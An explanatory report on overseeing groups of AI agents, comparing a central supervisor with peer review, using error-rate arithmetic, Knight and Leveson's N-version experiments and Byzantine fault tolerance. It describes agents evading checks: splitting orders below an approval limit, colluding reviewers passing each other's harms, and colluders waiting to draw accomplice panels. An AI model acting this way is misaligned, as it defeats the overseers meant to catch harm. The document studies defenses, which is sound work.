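# Central supervisors and peer checks in the oversight of AI agent groups

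## Supervisors, peer checks and the jobs of oversight

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to plan the next. Several agents that share a task, an environment or a communication channel form an agent collective. They need not exchange messages, because agents that edit the same files also affect each other. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts a shared file system as a link between agents. Oversight of a collective means noticing and responding when a member errs or misbehaves. One design gives this work to a single supervisor, and another divides it among the agents themselves or among several independent checkers. Many real systems combine the two.

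Suppose a company sets a hundred coding agents to work on its payment software. One agent is assigned to speed up refunds, and it does so by deleting a lookup that checks whether the company has already paid the refund. The code is tidy, and it passes the tests because none of them sends the same request twice. From then on, the company pays a second refund whenever a customer's request arrives twice.

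Although the case is imaginary, its setting is real. The payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 code changes a week that its agents wrote from start to finish, according to Stripe's *Minions*. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) reports that the code those agents handle supports more than $1 trillion in annual payments.

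At Stripe a person reviews each of these changes, but volume limits how much human review can catch. The industry foundation AAIF reports that nearly 10,000 proposed changes move through the software company Datadog every week, and that human reviewers cannot catch every fault in them. According to AINews, a model at OpenAI read tens of millions of records of coding agents' work in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000 to people, fewer than one in ten thousand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that even an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, while someone who approves only the plan cannot catch a wrong detail in its execution. Clean code also makes it easy to approve a change quickly. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns developers that they have probably approved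 an agent's work without realising it. So models do most of the reading, and people review the cases that models escalate. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes human oversight at this scale as the allocation of scarce attention.

### Four jobs

Oversight covers at least four jobs with different requirements: seeing what an agent did, judging it, stopping it, and finding out who is answerable.

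Seeing requires a transcript, the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning. In a collective, this record is split across agents. The refund agent may have deleted the lookup because another agent wrote a note saying it was redundant, and that note is in the other agent's transcript. Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain of actions and handoffs, with a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. Without separate identities, copies of the same agent can't be told apart in the log.

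Judging means deciding whether the deletion does harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgment among the things that oversight needs. A judge that reads only the refund agent's own summary, "removed redundant lookup", lacks this basis because it has nothing to check the summary against.

Stopping can mean blocking the change, suspending the agent or restoring the old code. A reviewer who arrives after the money has gone is too late to stop the payment. OpenAI's monitor, as AINews described it, evaluated actions after agents had taken them and did not itself stop any, though real-time blocking was planned. The reviewer must also be able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes permissions, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation in this capacity, along with coordination where several people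 share the duty. If the refund agent has launched helpers of its own, shutting it down may leave them running, so Reid and colleagues want a shutdown signal that passes down the chain.

Somebody also has to answer for the double payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes this from oversight: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." An agent cannot be held accountable, because dismissal and liability mean nothing to it, so responsibility must rest with a person or an organisation. Sometimes it is unclear who is responsible. Suppose two parts of the software each contain the lookup, and two agents each delete one copy, reasonably assuming that the other remains. Neither deletion alone causes the failure. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. They hold that better logs cannot fix it and suggest assigning accountability to named roles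 beforehand.

Each of the jobs can sit in one place or in many.

| Job | Central form | Distributed form |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | One log holds all hundred transcripts | Each agent keeps its own record |
| Judging | One model reads every change | Agents read one another's changes, or a panel of checkers does |
| Stopping | One gate controls what reaches the live software | Any agent can block or reverse a change |
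| Answering | One named manager answers for the project | Each team answers for the agents it launched |

Each row is a separate choice. A company can keep one log, let peers judge from it, give every peer a veto, and still name one manager who answers for the result. It can also appoint a single judge and leave the records scattered, in which case the judge will rule on the deletion without seeing the note that prompted it. Answerability is probably the hardest of the four to divide among several parties. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, finds no obstacle to including several human principals in supervision, but its analysis of responsibility is hard to extend in the same way.

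### Supervisors, peers and orchestrators

A supervisor is a single model that watches all the agents and can flag, block or stop them. A peer check is a review of one agent's work or conduct by another agent of the same standing. For example, the agent that maintains the company's ledger might read the refund change before it goes live. A panel of outside checkers also distributes the judging, but its members aren't peers of the agents they judge. Hybrid oversight combines a central overseer with checks by several others. Peers might read each change while a supervisor reads all the transcripts for patterns, and an objection from either would block the change.

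An orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and gathers results, is different from all of these. The field's terminology obscures the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering text, uses "Supervisor" for a design in which one model routes tasks to specialist workers. In the centralised systems that *InconLens* (2026) describes, the orchestrator splits up the request, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, revise or terminate. But it monitors only progress, so when the orchestrator of the payment project receives a message that refunds are faster and the tests pass, it ticks off the task, and the deletion counts as a success.

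An orchestrator can also handle safety if it is given that job and the means to do it, but it may be better to give coordination and safety to separate agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project-manager agent divided software work among eight coders. Review by the manager did not reliably make the team as safe as a lone agent, but making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file, helped. This design centralized authority over safety in a different agent from the one that assigned the work.

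### How checkers go wrong

A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Suppose the hundred agents produce 1,010 changes, of which ten are harmful. A checker that lets two of the ten through has a miss rate of 20 per cent. If it also flags 50 of the 1,000 harmless changes, its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Even at that low rate, only eight of its 58 flags mark harmful changes. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which changes were harmful. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work that human reviewers are asked to approve and counting how many they catch, and the same method works when the reviewer is a model.

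When a system has several checkers, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. A second checker is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. If both overlook deleted lookups, the second adds cost and a false sense of safety. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with an invented bank-fraud system. Its five agents have different specialities, from transaction monitoring to compliance, but all are built on the same base model. When fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

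Correlation also comes from what the same report calls conformity bias. Agents that can see each other's verdicts tend to agree with them, so one confident mistake can become the group's view. Hiding the verdicts until everyone has voted addresses conformity, but does nothing about a blind spot the agents already shared. That requires checkers that differ, and even different models may make many of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Those results came from leaderboards rather than code reviews, so they point to a risk for code review but don't reliably estimate its size.

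### The case for a centre

Some harms are visible only when many actions are viewed together. The 2025 Gradient Institute report describes a hypothetical retailer where any order above $10,000 needs the finance chief's approval, and an inventory agent that splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. A checker that reviews the orders one at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. A supervisor with a complete log is the obvious candidate to spot the pattern.

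A central supervisor can also make the final decision when agents disagree, as when the ledger agent and the refund agent disagree about the lookup. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical agents, credits central orchestration with global consistency and clear points of intervention, and warns that looser arrangements may be less reliable where safety is critical. Bad decisions are also easier to trace because there is one set of decisions to inspect. And the company can put its best model, its tightest permissions and most of its testing into securing the supervisor, whereas a hundred peer checkers would each need the same care.

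The main drawback of a central supervisor is that it is a single point of failure, a component whose failure disables the whole system of checks. Proponents of central designs mostly concede this. The medical survey lists it alongside delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the central model becomes a bottleneck for the text that has to pass through it, and recommends the design for teams of three to five agents. A group of a hundred is far larger, although a supervisor that only reads has less to do than an orchestrator that also directs. Reid and colleagues note a related problem with quality in their 2025 report. The specialists under an orchestrator generally don't see the full task, so the orchestrator's lapses reach all of them and they are badly placed to notice.

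### The case for distribution

The main attraction of peer checks is that if one checker crashes or accepts a bad argument, others remain. For the same reason, an attacker may gain little by winning over one judge of several, when winning over a sole judge would have been enough. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) turns this into a design rule that every harmful outcome must have at least two agents responsible for it to guard against one rogue, and more to guard against colluders. Peers may also have local knowledge that a supervisor lacks. For example, the agent that maintains the ledger knows why the lookup was there, which a supervisor skimming a hundred transcripts may not know.

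*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that a supervisory model can inherit the biases of the agents beneath it or get caught in the same feedback loops, because it rests on the same kind of internal representations. If the refund agent's training led it to treat such lookups as clutter, a supervisor with similar training may well do the same. The paper proposes building governance into the collective instead, an approach it calls Institutional AI. Agents would propose rule changes when they detect drift, rate one another's compliance and give less weight to offenders. Making rules, interpreting them and carrying out tasks would be separate roles. In the payment company, the agent that deleted the lookup could then neither approve its own change nor rewrite the rule for approvals.

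Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their proposal experimentally, and they intend it to extend human supervision, not replace it. The argument about inherited bias is a good one, but it applies to any checker that resembles what it checks, central or not, and most of all to a peer running on the same model. Bisconti and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that several supervisors may fail together or collude, and ask for diverse signals, redundant lines of observation and separate authority. A lone supervisor from a different model family might provide more diversity than a hundred identical peers, whose shared model is a single point of failure. The 2025 Gradient Institute report makes the corresponding point about whole organisations, that standardising on one model exposes everything to any flaw in that model, even though it looks prudent.

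A central supervisor may not always be available. The Cooperative AI Foundation's research agenda, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, starts from the premise that collusion and cascading failures are problems of agent populations, so methods built for single agents may not scale to them. It seeks ways to "detect, attribute, discourage, and control" unsafe behaviour, and the foundation would fund work on both central supervision and peer checks. This work includes displays that make a whole population legible to human overseers, and agents that keep a population stable where central mechanisms are "undesirable or infeasible". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, also combines the two approaches in a proposal where agents would trade with one another inside a contained market, subject to reputation, audit and oversight.

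The payment company owns all hundred of its agents, so it can install a supervisor over them at any time. But when its refund agent deals with agents owned by banks and shops, no single party can read every transcript or shut down every agent, and the owners would have to agree to create a central supervisor.

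## How error rates, workload and collusion change as checkers are added

Suppose a supervisor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The alternative is three peers, each of which misses 30 per cent of harmful actions and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. These rates, and those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. Assume for now that the peers err independently.

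The error rates depend heavily on the rule for combining the three verdicts. If a single flag stops an action, a harmful action gets through only when all three peers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. Three mediocre peers then miss far less than the supervisor does. But a harmless action also needs all three to pass it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7 per cent of the time, so false alarms stop the other 14.3 per cent of harmless actions. If stopping an action takes a majority, a harmful action gets through whenever two or three peers miss it, which happens 21.6 per cent of the time, and false alarms drop to 0.7 per cent.

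The table applies these rates to a day with 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful.

| Design | Harms missed | False alarms | Share of flags that mark a real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.0 | 100 | 8% |
| One peer | 3.0 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Three peers, any flag counts | 0.27 | 1,425 | 0.7% |
| Three peers, majority | 2.2 | 72 | 10% |

If a person needs five minutes to look into each flag, the supervisor's flags take about nine hours a day and the any-flag rule's take about 120, which is a full day's work for fifteen people. Compared with the supervisor, the any-flag rule raises about 1,800 more false alarms for each extra harm it catches. That may be worthwhile if the harms are large payments that nobody can recover and a false alarm means a short delay, but it isn't if the reviewers start approving flags unread.

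The comparison is also a little unfair to the supervisor, which could catch more harms if it too were allowed to flag 14 per cent of harmless actions. Engineers who design networks of radar sensors avoid this problem by capping the false-alarm rate and looking for the lowest miss rate under that cap. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) call this the Neyman–Pearson formulation in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. Under a cap of 1 per cent, three peers with the any-flag rule could each flag only about one harmless action in 300. They would have to flag much less readily than in the example, so each would miss more than 30 per cent of harms. The voting rule and the strictness of each checker therefore have to be chosen together, which quickly becomes hard as checkers are added. Even if an extra flag can never cancel an alarm, there are 168 ways to combine four yes-or-no verdicts and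 7,581 ways to combine five.

### Shared blind spots

The figure of 2.7 per cent holds only if the peers miss harms independently. If half of each peer's misses instead come from a blind spot common to all three, every peer overlooks the same 15 per cent of harms. Each peer still misses 30 per cent of harms overall, so the other 15 points fall among the remaining 85 per cent of harms, a miss rate of 17.6 per cent. If these other misses are independent, all three peers miss about half a per cent of the remaining harms together. The any-flag rule then misses 15 + 0.5 = 15.5 per cent of all harms, which is worse than the supervisor.

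If each peer's miss rate is *m* and the shared part is *c*, three peers under the any-flag rule miss *c* + (*m* − *c*)³ / (1 − *c*)² of all harms. With *m* at 30 per cent, the peers miss more than the supervisor's 10 per cent once *c* exceeds about 9 points, a little under a third of each peer's misses.

Adding more peers doesn't reduce the misses caused by the shared blind spot. Ten independent peers would almost never all miss the same harm, but ten with this blind spot still miss 15 per cent of harms. If their false alarms are independent, they also flag 40 per cent of harmless actions. Under the majority rule, the miss rate rises only from 21.6 to 22.0 per cent, because that rule gains little when a single peer notices what the others overlook.

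Testing the peers one at a time won't reveal a shared blind spot, since each misses 30 per cent of harms with or without it. The test has to record which planted harms all the peers miss. Out of 100 planted harms, all the peers would miss about three if their errors were independent and about fifteen if they shared the blind spot.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers were arguing over the same assumption, that failures are independent, decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a system of three fairly reliable programs is far more reliable than any one of them.

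In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

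Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed turned up at both universities, so having a common teacher doesn't explain the joint failures.

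Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a machine with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

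Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected. They said the programs came from a casual process and classroom programmers, the testing was inadequate and the problem was small. They conjectured that a rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

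In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA study had not tested independence because it counted identical faults. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson also said that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile analysed 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

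Knight and Leveson are clearly right on the narrow question. Their critics also conjectured that stricter development would reduce shared failures, but nobody had tested this with a controlled comparison. Voting still removed most failures in the experiment, though fewer than it would have if versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson said their results did not show that voting is useless. By the figures in their reply, single versions failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs and groups of three on about 0.004 per cent.

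Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different tools did not reliably prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs from different tools where both failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

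Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence for the method. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. As in the blind-spot model, voting couldn't remove mistakes that the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

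Mixing models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, but only 27 per cent when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, which is a concern for oversight because harmful actions are often unusual. The most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, at 97 against 98 per cent, so a company with one outstanding model may gain nothing by adding a weaker one's vote.

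All these experiments concern programs that give wrong answers, whereas a reviewer has to notice when someone else's work is harmful. The numbers therefore don't apply to reviewers, though language models also make the same errors as one another when they answer questions or judge each other's work.

### The amount of reviewing

If 100 agents each finish one piece of work, a supervisor does 100 reviews. Assigning three randomly chosen agents to each piece takes 300 reviews, and having every agent review every other agent's work takes 100 × 99 = 9,900. For *n* agents and *k* reviewers per piece, the three totals are *n*, *kn* and *n*(*n* − 1). With 1,000 agents, they are 1,000, 3,000 and 999,000. Full mutual review therefore soon becomes impractical, while random review by three agents takes, at any group size, three times as many reviews as a supervisor does.

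The totals don't show how the work is divided. Each peer in the random scheme reads three pieces, while the supervisor reads all hundred. If a review takes a minute and the supervisor reads one piece at a time, the last agent waits an hour and forty minutes. The company can run twenty copies of the supervisor to shorten the queue, but each copy sees only five pieces, and unless the copies share notes, the company loses one of its main reasons for having a supervisor.

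*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for catching misbehaving computers in a network. Every machine keeps a tamper-evident log of its messages, and other machines replay the log on a correct copy of the software to check its behaviour. The computing work grows in proportion to the number of inspectors per machine. Message traffic is the bigger problem, because guaranteeing that the network eventually catches every detectable fault requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of machines. This limits the system to some hundreds of machines. If a high probability of detection is enough, the message overhead grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, and much larger networks become feasible.

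Replay would be harder to use with language-model agents because it relies on a correct machine always doing the same thing with the same input. A language model often doesn't, so a reviewer that reruns an agent's task and gets a different result learns very little. The reviewer then has to judge the work directly, which takes more effort than comparing results and is subject to the error rates described at the start of this section.

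A hybrid can save some of the expense. Three cheap peers read every action and pass any that at least one of them flags to the supervisor, which makes the final decision. With the illustrative rates from before, and errors independent throughout, the supervisor reads about 1,435 actions a day instead of 10,000, and false alarms fall from 100 to 14. The miss rate rises from 10 to 12.4 per cent, because a harm now goes undetected if all three peers miss it or if the supervisor does. The hybrid costs less than having the supervisor read everything as long as a peer's review costs less than about 29 per cent of a supervisor's.

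### When the reviewers collude

So far the checkers have been honest but fallible. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 agents collude, and one of them does something harmful. If three reviewers are drawn at random from the other 99 agents, 19 of whom are its accomplices, the chance that all three are accomplices is (19 × 18 × 17) / (99 × 98 × 97), or 0.6 per cent. With 50 colluders, it is 11.7 per cent.

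These figures apply to the any-flag rule, where a single honest reviewer can stop the action. Under the majority rule, two accomplices are enough to let it through, and the chance of drawing at least two is already 9.3 per cent with 20 colluders.

But honest reviewers also miss some harms, which compounds the problem of collusion. The table assumes that accomplices never flag each other and that, as before, each honest reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of harms.

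| | 20 colluders | 50 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers are accomplices | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| At least two are accomplices | 9.3% | 49.2% |
| Harm gets through, any flag counts | 8.1% | 26.8% |
| Harm gets through, majority | 40.2% | 71.5% |

Twenty colluders raise the any-flag rule's miss rate from 2.7 to 8.1 per cent, just below the supervisor's 10 per cent. The majority rule does much worse, because with one accomplice on the panel, both honest reviewers have to notice the harm. Protection declines gradually as the number of colluders grows, without the sharp threshold found in protocols for Byzantine faults, which typically tolerate fewer than a third of members being faulty.

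The any-flag rule gives every reviewer a veto, which colluders can abuse. With 20 colluders, an honest agent's work has about an even chance of being assigned at least one of them as a reviewer, who can then block it. A group that can't get its own harmful work approved might still stop everyone else's work.

The draw of reviewers also has to be unpredictable. A colluder that learns who its reviewers are before it acts can behave well until it draws three accomplices. With 20 colluders, this takes about 160 draws on average, which an agent that submits work every few minutes reaches within a day or so. Drawing the reviewers only after the agent has committed to the work is safer.

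An accomplice can also help without serving on any panel. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a machine breaks the rules by requesting storage space twice without giving back the first allocation. The only machine that could report the violation grants the request and does not report it. The other machines see a proper grant, so they cannot expose the offender.

An honest supervisor from outside the pool misses 10 per cent of harmful actions whether 20 agents collude or 50, but a corrupt one misses them all. On average, a supervisor with a 19 per cent chance of being corrupt lets through as much as three any-flag peers do when half the agents collude. If colluders attempt ten harmful actions a day, the peers let through two or three every day. The supervisor lets through about one a day while it is honest and all ten once it is corrupt, with no other checker to raise the alarm. A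 company that can absorb a little harm every day but not a lot at once should prefer the peers even when the averages are the same.

That argument holds only if the colluders are a limited group. If all 100 agents run the same model, that model is a single point of failure, and the number of colluders could go from none to 100 in one step.

### What a verdict leaves out

The calculations so far apply when each reviewer sees the whole harm and either notices it or doesn't. Often a reviewer sees only part of it, and then what the reviewers tell each other matters. Distributed detection, a theory engineers developed for radar and other sensor networks, covers this case.

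In the model in Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection*, each sensor makes its own observation and sends a short message, perhaps a single bit, to a fusion centre, which then decides which of several hypotheses is true. The centre would decide best if it had all the observations, and how much it loses without them depends on the messages. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, call a system that forwards summaries "suboptimal compared to a centralized system" with undistorted access to all the observations.

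Suppose a project has ten parts, each with its own reviewer. One project in 1,000 conceals a harm spread over all ten parts, and a certain small oddity is twice as common in the parts of a harmful project as in those of a harmless one. In this project, every part has the oddity. A reviewer who sees one part should raise the odds of harm from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, which is still too low to flag, so all ten reviewers reasonably report "harmless". If the oddities arise independently within each kind of project, someone who sees all ten parts should double the odds ten times, a factor of 1,024, which makes harm about as likely as not.

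In this case the reviewers could fix the problem without sending any more data. If each reported "oddity" or "no oddity" instead of "harmful" or "harmless", one bit from each would give the centre all the information it needs. Tsitsiklis notes more generally that the messages most useful to the centre may be very poor as local verdicts. A panel of reviewers who report only "pass" or "fail" may therefore be discarding the evidence it was set up to collect.

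Changing the message won't always be enough. In the earlier example, two payment agents each deleted one of two copies of the refund lookup. Each deletion alone is ordinary tidying and is no more common in harmful projects than in harmless ones. Only the combination is evidence of harm, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the second copy has no reason to report the loss of the first. The reviewers' observations are no longer conditionally independent, meaning that even once we know whether the project is harmful, what one reviewer sees still helps predict what another will see. Most of the theory's simple results assume conditional independence, and Viswanathan and Varshney call finding the best solution without it intractable in general.

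*PeerReview* describes a similar case, in which a machine with ten units of storage promises five units to one client and eight to another. Each reply looks proper on its own, so the fault appears only when the clients compare replies and find that the machine has promised thirteen units. They can do this without a supervisor if they pool their records and know whose records to ask for.

With two sensors, a chain in which one passes its verdict to the other does at least as well as having both report to a separate centre. With many sensors, Viswanathan and Varshney note, the chain's chance of a miss shrinks much more slowly, and one broken link can spoil the result. A group of agents has much the same structure when each approves the work partly because the one before approved it.

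The theory also gives some support to local checkers. When sensors all observe the same thing, each with its own separate noise, summarising their readings loses little information. Chamberland and Veeravalli report that for several standard problems of this kind, a fixed communication budget works better when divided among many sensors that send one bit each than among fewer sensors that send more detail. This case resembles three reviewers who each read the whole of a risky change, but not ten reviewers who each read a tenth of a project.

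These comparisons also assume that the ideal centre makes perfect use of everything it receives, which a supervisor model given a hundred long transcripts may not do. Tsitsiklis acknowledges that summaries can be much preferable to raw data when the supervisor can't handle large amounts of information. The payment company would probably benefit from having every agent send the supervisor a short list of what it deleted, and keeping the full transcripts for the supervisor to open when two lists read together suggest a problem.

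## Byzantine fault tolerance and its use with language models

The figures for colluding reviewers are based on the assumption that someone honest counts the verdicts. A group without a supervisor has to count them itself, so a dishonest reviewer can tell one agent "pass" and another "block". Suppose the payment company runs its software at two sites, and an agent at each site installs the changes that reviewers have passed. If a reviewer gives the two agents different verdicts, the sites may end up running different refund code, even though both agents followed their instructions. The reviewer's conflicting verdicts are an example of a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different parties.

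The name comes from a puzzle that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a simpler problem in which one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. In the payment company, the commander would be a reviewer with a verdict to report, and the lieutenants would be the agents that act on it.

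### Three generals and one traitor

If messages are unsigned, a general can't prove what another general told him. A single traitor in a group of three can then defeat any method of reaching agreement.

In one case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has to attack, because his commander is loyal. In the other case, the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second, who is loyal, truthfully reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he has to attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to follow his order to retreat, because for all he knows the first lieutenant is lying, and so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

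Further rounds of messages don't help if the traitor keeps his story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field. The same three researchers had already given a rigorous proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980).

The result extends to larger groups. If nine generals had a method that withstood three traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. One traitor among the three would control only three parts, so the method would still work. Since three generals can't withstand one traitor, no such method exists for nine. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower this number.

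### Groups of four and ten

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant is a traitor, at least two of each loyal lieutenant's three values are correct, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal and report them truthfully. They therefore hold the same three values and make the same decision, retreating by default if there is no majority.

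The method adds another layer of relaying for each additional traitor. With ten generals and three traitors, the last layer alone takes up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages.

Later protocols use quorums instead. A quorum is the number of participants that must agree to make a decision, and in a group of 3*f* + 1 members it is 2*f* + 1. A larger quorum might be unreachable, since *f* members may be traitors who never answer, while a smaller one would allow two quorums with no honest member in common.

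In a group of ten reviewers with three traitors, a decision needs a quorum of seven. If seven reviewers endorsed installing a change and seven endorsed blocking it, there would be fourteen endorsements from ten reviewers, so at least four reviewers would have endorsed both. At most three of those could be traitors, so at least one would be honest, but honest reviewers never endorse both sides. The two decisions therefore can't both reach a quorum. The same is true of four reviewers with one traitor and a quorum of three, because any two quorums share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest.

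The table shows what happens when the group is one member too small. In every row, the quorum is the largest the group can reach if all the traitors stay silent.

| Members | Traitors | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Honest members in that overlap, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 | 1 |

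### Signatures and silence

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. A traitorous lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, because he would need the commander's signature on the false version. If a traitorous commander sends two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing them. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor among them, and the signed method of Lamport and colleagues ensures that the loyal lieutenants all follow the same order however many traitors there are. If the members then take a majority vote, the honest ones still have to outnumber the traitors. With *f* traitors, that takes 2*f* + 1 members, the number that Pease and colleagues give for systems with digital signatures.

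All this assumes that members can tell when somebody has failed to send a message, which requires a known limit on delays. The internet has no such limit, so a silent member may just be slow. For this reason, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors, even though it uses signatures. In a group of *n*, a member can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the traitors may never reply. But the *f* members who haven't replied might all be honest, in which case *f* of those who did reply are traitors. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies have to outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

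Language-model agents are often slow, and their response times vary a lot. A company that can't set a firm deadline for a review should therefore plan for 3*f* + 1 reviewers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, even if the reviewers sign all their messages.

### Messages and leaders

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one member acts as leader. It numbers each request and sends the proposal to the other members. Each of them then tells the whole group that it has received the proposal. A member that holds the proposal and 2*f* matching messages announces this to the group, and it carries out the request once it has 2*f* + 1 such announcements, including its own. The requester accepts a result after *f* + 1 identical replies, because at least one must come from an honest member.

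If every member takes part, these three steps take 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 24 for a group of four, 180 for ten and 19,800 for a hundred. If a hundred agents all reviewed one another's work, they would produce half that many reviews. But ordinary code sends and checks these messages, and most of them contain only a short fingerprint of the request. Castro and Liskov built a file system this way and found it only 3 per cent slower than a standard one with no copies. The same protocol would be very expensive if a language model had to read and write every message. Calling each model once for its verdict and letting code do the rest is much cheaper.

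A faulty leader can't get the group to accept two different requests under the same number, because the two quorums would share an honest member. But it can still stall the group. If no replies arrive, the requester sends its request to every member, and the members replace the leader with the next one in a fixed rotation. The next leader may be faulty too, so in the worst case the group goes through *f* faulty leaders in a row before it gets an honest one.

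The timeout for replacing a leader is hard to set. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov describes an earlier protocol that handles only crashes. Its leader sends regular signals even when idle, and the members replace it if the signals stop. A timeout that is too short causes needless replacements, while one that is too long leaves the group waiting. Some older systems expelled members that seemed faulty, which Castro and Liskov consider dangerous because an attacker can slow down honest members until the group expels them. This is usually easier than taking control of them.

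### What the guarantee assumes

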